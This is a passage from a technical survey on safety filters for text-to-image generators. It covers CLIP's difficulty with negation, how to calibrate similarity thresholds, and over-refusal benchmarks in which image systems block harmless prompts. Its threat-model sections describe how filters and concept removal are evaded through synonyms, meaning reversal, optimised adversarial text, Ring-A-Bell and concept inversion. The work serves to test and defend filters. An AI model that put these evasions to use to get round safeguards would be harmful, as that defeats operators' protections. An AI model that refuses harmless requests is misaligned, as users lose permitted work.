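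Alshehri and colleagues show this more generally by splitting a query's embedding into a mixture of the embeddings of the things it names and a remainder, which includes the effect of "not". The named things dominate the score. Amplifying the remainder raised accuracy on negated queries from 12% to about 66%, but it can't fix "neither A nor B" queries. For those, the remainder was right only 17% of the time, because it tracks how prominent the named things are in an image rather than whether they are absent.

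As with "hot" and "cold" in the table of adjectives, the embeddings differ, but the difference lowers their cosine similarity only slightly. Two embeddings of length 1 that are 0.31 apart have a cosine similarity of 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95. If the figure for everyday objects also holds for prohibited concepts, "not violence" would score about 0.95 against "violence", and a prompt filter would block it at almost any usable threshold.

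### Amplifying the negation signal

Several groups have proposed fixes, but none has tested one in a safety filter. The effect there has to be inferred from other tasks, mostly image search.

The simplest idea is to strengthen the signal that already exists. Sammani and colleagues' classifier yields a direction that separates negated captions from the rest. When a query contains a negation, they shift the encoder's activations along that direction at every layer. This method, which they call steering, doesn't change the encoder's weights. They tested it by searching 25,000 photos with 900 short queries they had written, each asking for one or two things and excluding another. A vision-language model judged whether the top result matched the query and left out the excluded thing.

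With the largest judge, steering raised the success rate from 44.9% to 54.3%, compared with 53.1% for a version of CLIP fine-tuned on 12 million synthetic examples. The fine-tuned version did slightly better with two smaller judges, so the two methods are about equal on the top result, although steering needed only the 4,000 captions. Both still failed on nearly half the queries, which Sammani and colleagues had designed to be simple.

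Steering requires access to the encoder's internal layers, so a filter could use it on an open encoder but not on one offered only as a service. The direction is also the same for every prompt, so it marks a prompt as negated but the rest of the encoder has to determine what is absent. Before relying on steering, a builder should check that it doesn't lower the "violence" score of a prompt such as "a fight in a street with no cars".

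Cao's repair needs only the finished embeddings. It calculates how much each embedding dimension helps place a sentence closer to its paraphrases than to its negations, averages this over a set of training examples, and gives the helpful dimensions more weight. In Cao's tests, the reweighted embeddings handled negation significantly better.

This method suits a prompt filter because it compares texts with texts. But giving negation more weight leaves less for the subject, so Cao uses the new weights only for tasks that involve negation and keeps the original embeddings for everything else. A filter needs to detect both the subject of a prompt and whether it is negated. A sensible filter would probably use the original score for the subject, then a reweighted score to check for negation.

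### Fine-tuning on negated captions

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Know "No" Better*, trace the problem to CLIP's training data. Of the 414 million captions in one large public collection, only 0.7% contain a negation, and many of those negations are unrelated to the picture, as in a caption for a photo of ribs with the claim that you will not fail with this technique. Park and colleagues therefore used language models to write accurate negated captions, such as ones noting the absence of an object that would be plausible in the scene. They fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder on 229,000 image-caption pairs and left the image encoder unchanged, so that the result, NegationCLIP, could replace the original text encoder in existing systems.

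The smallest model's accuracy at choosing between a caption that says something is present and one that says it is absent rose from 71% to 80%, and its accuracy at choosing between two image patches for a negated description rose from 58% to 64%. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, fell by about one percentage point, while the larger models' ImageNet accuracy changed by less than half a point in either direction.

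Park and colleagues also put the new text encoder into Stable Diffusion without retraining the generator. They generated five images for each of 107 prompts that excluded something, and had another model check that the subject was present and the excluded thing absent. The share of images that passed rose from 0.295 to 0.449 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 0.308 to 0.421 in the larger SDXL. Park and colleagues claim a gain of more than 0.15 on both, but their figures give 0.113 for SDXL. On a general test of how well images match their prompts, version 1.4's score stayed about the same, while SDXL's fell from 0.849 to 0.802.

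These results complicate the case for a negation-aware filter. With the original encoder, about 70% of the images either lacked the subject or included what the prompt excluded. Given "a battlefield with no blood", such a generator may well draw the blood, so blocking the prompt might prevent a bloody image even though the user asked for one without blood. Giving the filter a better encoder than the generator would let more of these prompts through, so the operator would need an image filter to catch the failures. Both generators are several years old, and newer ones may follow negations better.

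Fine-tuning also helps less on some tasks than on others. Alshehri and colleagues compared CLIP with five fine-tuned versions on two tests of negation. In one, the model chooses between two captions for an image, and in the other, it ranks images for the query "no X". Guessing scores 50% on both. The last column gives the share of captions for which the right photo is among the top five results, as a check on ordinary image search.

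| Encoder | Choosing a caption (%) | Ranking images for "no X" (%) | Ordinary search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 58.0 | 11.2 | 55.3 |
| NegCLIP | 66.0 | 9.3 | 69.3 |
| CoN-CLIP | 67.7 | 17.2 | 52.3 |
| CLIP-NegFull | 73.7 | 12.7 | 54.7 |
| NegCLIP-NegFull | 77.3 | 10.9 | 69.6 |
| NegationCLIP | 76.3 | 19.0 | 68.6 |

The first two columns differ because of how the shift affects each comparison. When one image is compared with "dog" and "no dog", its similarity to "dog" counts equally on both sides and cancels out, so even a small shift in the right direction gives the right answer. When "no dog" is compared with many images, their similarity to "dog" doesn't cancel out. A filter with a fixed threshold resembles the second case because it compares many inputs with one concept, so caption-choice scores are a poor basis for choosing its encoder.

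Sammani and colleagues found that CoN-CLIP returns irrelevant images for negated queries. They cite earlier work in which it gave all negated captions nearly the same embedding, whatever the captions negated. In a prompt filter, this could give a violent prompt with an incidental "no" nearly the same embedding as a harmless one. This is easy to check by encoding a few dozen unrelated negated prompts and comparing their embeddings.

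### Add-on modules

Another approach leaves CLIP as it is and corrects its scores afterwards. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just What's There*, call theirs CLIPGlasses. A small classifier decides whether a text contains a negation. If it does, one module estimates the embedding of the negated thing (the dog in "no dog") and another sets a penalty strength λ between 0 and 1. The score is then

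ordinary similarity − λ × (the image's similarity to the negated thing)

and the penalty applies only when that second similarity is positive. Texts without a negation keep their ordinary scores, as long as the classifier recognises them correctly.

On test data from the same source as its training data, CLIPGlasses scored 96.6%, compared with 99.7% for CoN-CLIP. On a different test with four options per question, CLIPGlasses scored 34.5% and CoN-CLIP 25.7%, and Xiao and colleagues base their claim of better generalisation on this result. But Alshehri and colleagues report the same 25.7% for CoN-CLIP on what appears to be the same test, and 39.3% for unmodified CLIP. If it is the same test, CLIPGlasses did worse on it than unmodified CLIP.

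Kang and colleagues' remedy compares every word of the text with every patch of the image, instead of reducing each text and image to one vector. This produces a grid with a row for each word. They replace the rows for words such as "not" with fixed patterns, then train a small network to score the grid. On two four-option tests of negation, this raised CLIP's accuracy from 41.5% to 48.6% and from 37.9% to 49.0%, but accuracy at classifying flowers dropped from 67.7% to 43.7%. In Alshehri and colleagues' comparison, the method ranked the right photo in the top five for only 34.6% of ordinary captions, compared with 55.3% for a smaller, unmodified CLIP.

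Alshehri and colleagues got the largest gains by handling the logic outside the encoder. A language model splits the query into the things it names and marks each as present or absent. CLIP scores the image against each thing separately, and a formula turns each score into a probability *p*. The method uses 1 − *p* for anything marked absent. With their settings, an image that scores 0.28 against "dog" gets a *p* of 0.86, so it gets 0.14 for "no dog". The method ranked images correctly for "no X" 88.7% of the time, compared with 11.2% for CLIP alone.

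The full method, LCSE, uses these probabilities to adjust the ordinary score rather than replace it. It scored 88.0% at choosing between captions in a negation test and left ordinary search almost unchanged, at 55.2%. Search took about 4% longer, not counting the language model. LCSE still depends on CLIP recognising the individual objects. Over a wider set of logical queries, its accuracy was 90% when CLIP detected every named object reliably, but 76% when CLIP was poor at detecting at least one of them.

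All three of these add-ons compare a text with an image, which limits their use in a filter, because an image filter usually has no negation to correct and a prompt filter has no image yet. A prompt filter could still use the idea behind LCSE. It would split "a crowd with no violent behaviour" into a crowd, which is present, and violent behaviour, which is absent, and compare only the crowd with its list of prohibited concepts. The splitting step identified the named things correctly 99.9% of the time on simple captions, but users who want to get past a filter will write prompts that are harder to split. It also requires running a language model on every prompt, and an operator who can do that could ask the model directly whether the prompt breaks the policy.

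## Setting a similarity threshold and reading its errors

The simplest similarity filter makes no attempt to work out what a prompt includes or excludes. It blocks a prompt or an image whenever

max cos(*x*, *c*) > *t*

Here *x* is the embedding of the prompt or image, *t* is the threshold, and the maximum is the highest score against any prohibited concept *c*. If a harmless prompt scores above a prohibited one, as in the two-number encoder example, no value of *t* classifies both correctly.

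### One threshold, two kinds of error

In an example with invented scores, an operator has listed "a violent crowd". The paraphrase "a mob attacking people in the street" scores 0.70, and the opposite, "a peaceful crowd", scores 0.80.

| Threshold | Paraphrase (0.70) | Opposite (0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.70 | blocks | blocks |
| 0.70 to just under 0.80 | lets through | blocks |
| 0.80 and above | lets through | lets through |

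Every threshold that catches the paraphrase also blocks the opposite. Rescaling the scores doesn't help if their order stays the same. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) examined a system that mapped its embeddings into a hyperbolic (curved) space before comparing them, and proved that this left every ranking unchanged.

With many prompts, the scores form overlapping groups, and a threshold blocks some share of each. Here is another invented example:

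| Threshold | Prohibited prompts blocked | Opposites blocked | Other harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 97% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 85% | 90% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 75% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 40% | 0% |

A threshold of 0.6 looks good on a test set with few opposites. With the same filter and threshold, the false positive rate is 2.9% when opposites make up 1% of the harmless prompts and 46% when they make up half. A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the harmless prompts used to measure it.

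Even a low false-positive rate can mean that most blocked prompts are harmless, because prohibited prompts are usually rare. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 prompts are prohibited and that 1% of the rest are opposites. At a threshold of 0.6, the filter blocks 850 prohibited prompts and about 2,850 harmless ones, so about three in four blocked prompts are harmless.

### How realistic the example is

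*Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (Blagec, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports the same order in real scores. With the sent2vec encoder, sentence pairs that experts had rated as highly similar had an average cosine similarity of 0.71. The average was 0.97 for pairs that contradicted each other through a negation and 0.98 for pairs that did so through an antonym. Antonym pairs scored highest and truly similar pairs lowest with all six encoders in the study, though one encoder's averages ranged only from 0.97 to 0.99. The encoders are old and the groups tiny (11 similar pairs, 13 negations and 7 antonyms), so the order is more informative than the exact figures.

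Frias has a good explanation for this order. People usually reverse a sentence by changing a word or two, but they paraphrase it by replacing most of the words. On a scale from 0 to 1, a typical reversal in Frias's examples had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, while a full rewording had only 0.06. A similarity score that mainly tracks wording will therefore rank reversals first.

To separate the effects of wording and meaning, Frias built sentence pairs covering all four combinations of same or opposite meaning and similar or different wording. When paraphrases and reversals had the same word overlap, the two strongest of nine encoder configurations distinguished them with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90. When the reversals used similar words and the paraphrases different ones, as in normal writing, the AUC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 tests, meaning every reversal scored above every paraphrase.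 The two encoders come from the BGE and mxbai families, in which Cao found that negations scored very close to the original sentences. Cao didn't match the word overlap of paraphrases to that of negations, so the encoders may represent negation better than Cao's results suggest.

A filter with one threshold can't make much use of that ability. The best thresholds for similar and different wording differed by a median of 0.26, and the filter has no information about which case applies. Frias also tried five thresholds taken from existing software and published recommendations. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each class, where guessing gives 0.5) had a median of 0.525 and never exceeded 0.70.

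One system that Frias audited uses similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction to an AI agent still means the same thing. It approved all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one, with a similarity of 0.96, that turned an order to withhold a drug into an order to give it. A safety filter blocks text when similarity is high, so the same scores would produce false positives there.

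Frias then tried to improve the decision by using word overlap as well as similarity. Balanced accuracy was 0.75 on the texts used to develop the system's tests but 0.53 on texts from a separate writing session. The study is small, with 10 pairs per combination for each of two tasks, and it concerns instructions to agents rather than image prompts. But it's a good reason not to trust a threshold tested only on examples from one source.

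### The Stable Diffusion v1.4 filter

The best-known similarity filter checks images rather than prompts. It came with Stable Diffusion v1.4 in 2022 without documentation, and Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked out its design from the public code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022). The filter compares CLIP's embedding of each finished image with 17 fixed embeddings of sensitive concepts. If the image's similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's own threshold, the user gets a black image instead.

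The filter also has three "special care" concepts. If an image is close to one of these, the filter lowers the thresholds for the 17 sensitive concepts, but it doesn't block the image for that reason alone. In an example with invented numbers, an image that scores 0.24 against a concept with a threshold of 0.25 normally passes. If the image is also close to a special care concept and the threshold drops to 0.23, the filter blocks it.

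Separate thresholds are better than a single one because a high score for one concept may be ordinary for another. The special care rule is also sensible, since the same borderline image can be more serious in some contexts than in others. Neither feature changes how images rank within a concept. All 20 embeddings can only count against an image, and the filter has no embedding for a harmless opposite that could count in its favour.

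*No Safe Dose* (2026) compares Stable Diffusion's filter with LlavaGuard, a newer image filter built on a vision-language model trained to judge images against a safety policy. On 7.94 million images collected to train a generator, Stable Diffusion's filter flagged 2.43% and LlavaGuard flagged 1.21%. Stable Diffusion's filter passed 97.9% of the images that LlavaGuard considered safe, but the 2.1% it flagged comes to about 165,000 images, or roughly 85% of all its flags. When nearly all images are safe, two filters can agree on almost every image and still disagree about most of the images that either one flags. These disagreements aren't necessarily false positives, because LlavaGuard also makes mistakes and the two filters enforce different policies.

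### Untrained similarity on CoPro

Liu and colleagues ran the clearest test of plain similarity for prompt filters. They built CoPro, a collection of unsafe prompts that a language model wrote around listed concepts, along with safe versions that leave the concept out. They used it to test two similarity measures without further training. One compares CLIP embeddings, and the other, BERTScore, matches the words of two texts using BERT embeddings. They tuned a single threshold for each measure on separate validation prompts.

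The unsafe prompts come in three versions. One names a listed concept, one uses a synonym, and one replaces the concept with adversarial text, which is optimised to have a similar embedding. About half the prompts in each test are safe, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5.

| Method | Measure | Explicit | Synonyms | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | accuracy | 0.628 | 0.557 | 0.504 |
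| CLIP similarity | AUC | 0.697 | 0.587 | 0.504 |
| BERTScore | accuracy | 0.632 | 0.549 | 0.509 |
| BERTScore | AUC | 0.783 | 0.591 | 0.481 |
| Word list | accuracy | 0.805 | 0.549 | 0.587 |

On explicit prompts, CLIP and BERTScore both did much worse than a simple word list. On synonyms, where similarity should have the advantage, CLIP was less than one percentage point better than the word list and BERTScore was no better. The results were similar for 145 concepts that Liu and colleagues had kept separate from their main list of concepts, though BERTScore reached 0.739 on the explicit prompts for those concepts.

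The AUC, which here compares unsafe prompts with safe ones, doesn't depend on a threshold, so it helps show whether errors come from a badly chosen threshold or from scores that overlap too much. BERTScore had an AUC of 0.783 on explicit prompts. If the safe and unsafe scores both follow bell curves of the same width, the best threshold would give an accuracy of about 0.71. Its actual accuracy was 0.632, so a different threshold would probably have helped. For synonyms, its AUC of 0.591 limits accuracy to about 0.56 under the same assumption, and its accuracy was already 0.549. CLIP was within about 1.5 percentage points of its limit on all three versions. A builder whose filter is this close to its limit would do better to change the score than to keep adjusting the threshold.

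Plain similarity can do even worse on prompts from another source. Liu and colleagues also combined I2P, a public set of unsafe prompts, with safe captions from the COCO photo collection. CLIP's AUC was 0.299, so a random safe caption scored higher than a random unsafe prompt about 70% of the time. They don't explain why, but the prompts and captions probably differ in style, which may have affected CLIP's scores.

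CoPro doesn't show how much of the overlap comes from opposites, because its safe prompts remove the prohibited concept without necessarily reversing it. For instance, the safe version of "a man gets murdered" is "a man gets kissed", and kissing isn't the opposite of murder.

### Choosing a threshold from harmless prompts

An operator can set a threshold without any prohibited examples by deciding what share of harmless prompts the filter may block. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, do this for a filter that uses a generator's internal activations early in the drawing process, but the method works with any score. They keep a set of harmless prompts apart from the training data. For a new prompt with score *s*, they calculate

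(1 + number of those prompts that score at least *s*) / (1 + total number of those prompts)

and block the new prompt if the result is at or below a chosen level α. They used 200 harmless prompts and an α of 0.075. This works out as blocking a new prompt if at most 14 of the 200 score as high as it does.

If new harmless prompts resemble the 200, the false positive rate will be at most 7.5% on average over possible sets of 200 prompts. For any one set, the true rate will usually be between about 4% and 11%, so a larger set is worth using.

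The guarantee covers only harmless prompts like those in the set. In the second invented example, a threshold of 0.6 blocks 2% of ordinary harmless prompts but 90% of opposites, and testing on a set with no opposites would not reveal the second figure. Adding opposites to the set exposes the problem but doesn't solve it, because letting even 60% of them through requires a threshold of 0.8, at which the filter misses three quarters of the prohibited prompts.

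Longer concept lists tend to block more harmless prompts because each added concept is another way for a prompt to exceed a threshold. If each of 17 concepts blocked 0.5% of harmless prompts and their errors were independent, the whole list would block 8.2% of them. CoPro's main list has 578 concepts, so keeping the total at 5% under the same assumption would require each concept to block only about 1 harmless prompt in 11,000. In practice, the total grows more slowly because related concepts tend to block the same prompts. For a filter with one threshold, the safest approach is to calibrate the threshold on each prompt's highest score across the whole list, since that is the score the filter uses.

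### Over-refusal in text-to-image systems

Researchers call the blocking of harmless requests over-refusal. The main benchmark for image generators comes from Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*. It contains 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky, such as a scene from a stage production of *Macbeth* with a bloody dagger, and 1,785 harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues tested five systems on a sample of 1,800 harmless prompts and on all the harmful ones, with a smaller sample for the ChatGPT version of DALL·E 3:

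| System | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Harmful prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 18.5 | 57.2 |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1 | 48.6 |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9 | 54.6 |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7 | 76.3 |

Stable Diffusion's only safeguard in this test was a filter based on CLIP similarity, which refused few harmless prompts because it blocked almost nothing. About 80% of the harmful prompts produced an image that a panel of three vision-language models classified as harmful. Cheng and colleagues blame CLIP's limitations and a concept list that mostly covers sexual content. Even for sexual content, the system refused only 16.5% of harmful prompts, along with 7.5% of harmless ones. For violence, it refused 1.5% of each.

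The refusal rates for harmless prompts in the table are much higher than an operator should expect from ordinary users, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, refused often enough in eight attempts. They also set FLUX1.1 Pro to its strictest level. All five systems are now old.

Each harmful prompt in OVERT is a rewritten version of a harmless one, so the refusal rate should be higher for the harmful versions. But in the illegal activities category, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones, and FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% and 58.4%. Cheng and colleagues suspect serious flaws in the two systems' safeguards. The researchers' selection of prompts may also have contributed, because the harmless prompts in this category had to meet the strictest requirement for refusals by Chameleon-7B, and they describe no such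 requirement for the harmful versions.

Li and colleagues ran seven filters on 1,600 of OVERT's harmless prompts, with two generators. A text classifier blocked 38%, and GuardT2I, which uses a language model to turn the prompt's embedding back into text, blocked 26% to 33%. Latent Guard, the trained filter that Liu and colleagues built to improve on plain similarity, blocked 14% to 16%. The two best filters, one of them Li and colleagues' own, blocked 5% to 8%. Both use information from inside the generator, but the comparison doesn't show whether this is why they did better. The filters that could learn from examples had received 200 OVERT prompts beforehand, so an operator who skips that step may block more harmless prompts.

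Newer systems still differ greatly in how often they return no image. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a study of stereotypes in generated images, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests and for 44% of those about race, while GPT Image 2 returned none for 0.3% of requests. Nano Banana 2 refused some neutral prompts on all three attempts, including one about Bangladesh's social environment toward women. Many of the study's prompts concern sensitive subjects, so these figures don't represent ordinary use either.

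No published study seems to measure separately how often text-to-image safety filters block antonyms. OVERT groups its prompts by subject, with no category for opposites or negations. Cheng and colleagues generated the prompts with a language model, which they told to avoid contrasting words such as "but". A few prompts come close to expressing an opposite, including one about ways to overcome a desire for self-harm, but there is no separate figure for them. At least some work on language models has the same gap. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) lists 18 types of harmless prompt that look dangerous, including words with two meanings and violent verbs aimed at harmless targets, but none is based on opposites or negation.

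*SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and Krishna, 2025) is the closest test for images. Its 3,020 images are in pairs, made by editing, that differ only in the feature that determines whether the image is safe, such as an insulting gesture. The pairs exposed weaknesses in vision-language models. A builder could also use them to test a similarity filter, although an image without an insulting gesture isn't the opposite of one with the gesture.

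What counts as a false positive is unclear for negated prompts. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026) covers 916,272 images from six generators, some closed commercial systems, and finds that they often draw what the prompt excludes. Park and colleagues' results suggested the same for older generators, so blocking a negated prompt isn't always a mistake. A builder should therefore record both what the prompt asks for and what the generator draws. Antonyms should give a cleaner measure of false positives, because "a peaceful crowd" doesn't mention violence and a generator has less reason to draw it.

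## Which evasions the filter must withstand

Some users deliberately look for prohibited prompts that the filter scores too low. A builder can prepare for them by writing a threat model, a short statement of who might try to get past the filter, what they can send to it and what they know about it. Papers that propose defences are a good starting point, because testing a defence requires assuming an attacker with particular abilities.

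### What evasions exploit

Evasions differ in which weakness of the system they use:

- Synonyms and paraphrase exploit the gap between a concept and the phrases on the operator's list.
- Meaning reversal exploits the way a filter treats opposites and negations. If the filter lets denials through, a prohibited request worded as a denial may pass too, and the generator may draw what the prompt tells it to leave out.
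- The antonym path is the line through embedding space from a term to its opposite, along which mainly one attribute changes. A text can therefore pick up a prohibited attribute while the rest of its embedding still resembles that of a harmless text.
- Some text lies near a concept in embedding space without naming it. It can lead the generator to the prohibited picture while looking harmless or meaningless to a reader.
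- Concept inversion exploits what a generator can still draw after concept removal, and works with an embedding rather than with words.

Synonyms and paraphrase need no technical skill, so a builder should expect them most often. Plain CLIP similarity was only slightly better than guessing on CoPro's synonyms, and removing the concept from the generator may not help much either. Das and colleagues tested seven concept-removal methods with I2P prompts, which tend to produce nude or violent images without naming the concept. On a scale from 0 to 1, the images still scored 0.57 to 0.87 for nudity and 0.55 to 0.92 for violence. *AEGIS* (2026), which proposes another removal method, also found that a generator could still draw nudity from benign prompts after removal. It describes a concept as a cluster of related phrases that lead the generator to similar predictions, so removing one phrase may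 leave others that still produce the concept.

Researchers don't seem to have tested meaning reversal in prompts as a deliberate evasion. The closest test, by Das and colleagues, used pictures containing the name of an acceptable concept, such as "peaceful", because CLIP tends to respond to words written inside a picture. Unsafe Diffusion, the trained image classifier, missed 91% of violent images in this test, but it had already missed 90% with ordinary prompts.

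The closest match for the antonym path is Ring-A-Bell, a testing tool that uses contrasts between prompts with and without a concept. With an adapted version, Unsafe Diffusion's miss rate rose from 39% to 95% for nudity but fell from 90% to 50% for violence, so the evasion doesn't work equally well on every concept.

A filter can sometimes catch optimised text because the text reads like gibberish, but a builder shouldn't rely on this. *DiSCO* (2026) notes that newer methods use a language model to write fluent text that is hard to flag.

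### What an outsider can do

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists five earlier evasions of concept removal and the access each requires. Four of them, including concept inversion, need the weights of the protected model, while the fifth, Ring-A-Bell, does not.

This understates what outsiders can do. Someone with the weights can find a prompt that evades the filter, and anyone can then type it into a hosted service that runs the same model. An attacker without the exact weights can prepare an evasion on a similar public model and hope it transfers, a case that *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) includes in its threat model. Concept inversion is the exception, because it produces an embedding, which users can't type as a prompt.

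Outsiders can also try repeatedly. If a filter misses 5% of prohibited prompts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and users can learn from each refusal, so the chance may well be higher. A threat model should include how many attempts the service allows.

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, compared several kinds of access on the same models. They used three methods to remove everyday objects, such as airplanes and dogs, from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then measured how often the removed object appeared in the images:

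| Input | ESD (%) | UCE (%) | Receler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts that name the object | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Ring-A-Bell prompts | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding learned on the public base model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Embedding learned on the protected model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |

The last row shows concept inversion with full access. Receler's training against adversarial prompts explains its good result in the second row, but gave it much less protection against an embedding learned on its own weights. The third row is less reassuring than it looks, because a modified version of that test raised the rates for ESD and UCE to 74.0% and 54.2%.

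Weng and colleagues call the third row "black-box" because the attacker never sees the protected model's weights. But the attacker still has to insert an embedding, so the row applies only to services that accept users' own embeddings, for instance to personalise images.

Image-editing services have a further weakness. Weng and colleagues also started generation from data derived from an existing image, as some editing tools do. Even when they prepared that data on the public model and gave no text, the removed object reappeared in 57.3% of images with ESD, 95.2% with UCE and 79.0% with Receler. A prompt filter cannot stop this because there is no prompt to check.

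For most operators, the threat model comes down to a few cases:

| What the person has | Evasions to plan for | Where to put the defence |
|---|---|---|
| A text box on a hosted service | Synonyms, paraphrase, meaning reversal, and optimised text prepared elsewhere | Prompt filter and image filter |
| A hosted service that also accepts images or embeddings | The same, plus inputs prepared on a public model | Image filter, and limits on what users can upload |
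| The model's weights | All of these, plus concept inversion and further training | The weights themselves |

The last and hardest case is someone with the model's weights, who can switch off the filters and train the model further. Weng and colleagues cite work in which training on a few samples revived removed concepts. *Patronus* (2025), which proposes a defence for this case, argues that neither filters nor existing retraining methods are effective against it.

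### Concept inversion after concept removal

Das and colleagues ran concept inversion against the same seven removal methods. They scored each image by using a reference copy of CLIP, separate from the protected system, to compare it with the prohibited concept and with an acceptable one ("clean" for nudity). The nudity score was between 0.92 and 1.00 for all seven methods.

A high score doesn't necessarily mean that an image is very explicit, because the score only compares the image's similarity to nudity with its similarity to "clean". The formula that Das and colleagues print can't produce a score above 0.88, so they presumably also applied CLIP's usual temperature of 1/100. An image would then score 0.92 if its cosine similarity to nudity were just 0.024 higher than its similarity to "clean".

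The results for celebrities are better evidence that inversion undoes removal than the results for nudity, because the seven methods had largely failed to remove nudity before any attack. After UCE removed Taylor Swift, prompts with her name scored 0.02, and concept inversion raised the score to 0.99. For Brad Pitt, it rose from 0.05 to 1.00. UCE had stopped the names from producing pictures of these celebrities, but other points in the embedding space still produced them.

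*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) reports that inversion works significantly worse for concepts that a generator's training data barely covered. This suggests that the removed concepts were still in the generator and that inversion recovers them, although it could in principle teach the generator new ones.

One of the seven methods, Moderator, did resist inversion for characters and celebrities, with scores of 0.00 to 0.45. But it also damaged the generator, reducing the match between ordinary prompts and their pictures for those concepts to 46–86% of the original model's level.

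Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, found much the same trade-off. They distinguish methods that steer the generator away from a concept from methods that make it less able to draw the concept at all. They tested seven methods on ten objects and three art styles, and used classifiers to check whether the concept appeared. The last column shows how often the generator could still draw unrelated concepts:

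| Method | Ordinary prompts (%) | Concept inversion (%) | Unrelated concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.2 |

All seven methods appear successful on ordinary prompts, where at most 4.4% of images contain the concept, but these results are almost no help in predicting how a method will perform under inversion. The three methods that best resisted inversion also damaged unrelated concepts the most. These rates are lower than Das and colleagues' scores partly because an object classifier has to pick the right label from many, whereas the reference CLIP chooses between two.

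STEREO resists concept inversion because, according to *SuMa* (2025), it repeatedly searches for embeddings that still bring the concept back, then removes them all from the original model at once. *BARRIER* (2026) reports that concept inversion produced nudity 94.7% of the time on an unprotected model and 4.2% on one protected by STEREO. With AdvUnlearn, which also trains against evasions, the rate was 66.3%, even though the adversarial text attack Ring-A-Bell never succeeded against it. A defense that withstands adversarial text may therefore still fail against inversion. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that its own method is also weak against inversion, though it does well against other attacks.

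An image filter still has to recognise the images that concept inversion produces. When Das and colleagues adapted concept inversion to target filters, the Unsafe Diffusion filter caught every nude image but missed 75% of violent images and all the disturbing and hateful ones. Their own filter also caught every nude image and did much better on the other categories.

### Steering away from the recovered embedding

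Defenders can also use the embedding that concept inversion recovers. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) steer the generator away from it in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper.

They start from a conflict between two kinds of protection. Concept removal changes the weights, while safety guidance leaves them alone and steers each image away from a list of unwanted words. One guidance method, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), replaces the generator's prediction at each step with

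*u* + λ(*p* − *u*) − μ(*n* − *u*)

Here *u* is the prediction with no text, *p* the prediction for the user's prompt, and *n* the prediction for the unwanted words. The numbers λ and μ set the strength of each push. If removal has taught the generator to ignore the word "nudity", *n* nearly equals *u*, so the last term is close to zero and the guidance has little effect.

Shin and colleagues therefore replace the unwanted words with an embedding recovered from the protected model by concept inversion. The generator still responds to this embedding, so *n* differs from *u* again. They make the same replacement in SAFREE, which adjusts the parts of a prompt's embedding that are too close to unwanted terms. Neither the removal method nor the guidance method needs any other change.

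They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 after a removal method called DUO, with 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts for nudity and 150 I2P prompts for violence. An automatic detector judged whether each image was safe. A second measure compared it with the image that the original model would have drawn, where 1 means no visible difference. One of DUO's four strength settings gave these results:

| Protection | Nudity: safe (%) | Nudity: similarity | Violence: safe (%) | Violence: similarity |
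|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUO alone | 71.6 | 0.77 | 61.3 | 0.82 |
| DUO and SLD, with words | 71.6 | 0.74 | 76.0 | 0.78 |
| DUO and SLD, with recovered embedding | 98.9 | 0.63 | 88.0 | 0.69 |
| DUO and SAFREE, with words | 68.4 | 0.67 | 79.3 | 0.73 |
| DUO and SAFREE, with recovered embedding | 95.8 | 0.59 | 94.7 | 0.68 |

The recovered embedding clearly works better than words at this setting, but it also changes the images more. Some change is unavoidable, because a safe image must differ from the unsafe original. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that this kind of guidance leaves unsafe content in the image when it is too weak and also suppresses harmless features when it is too strong.

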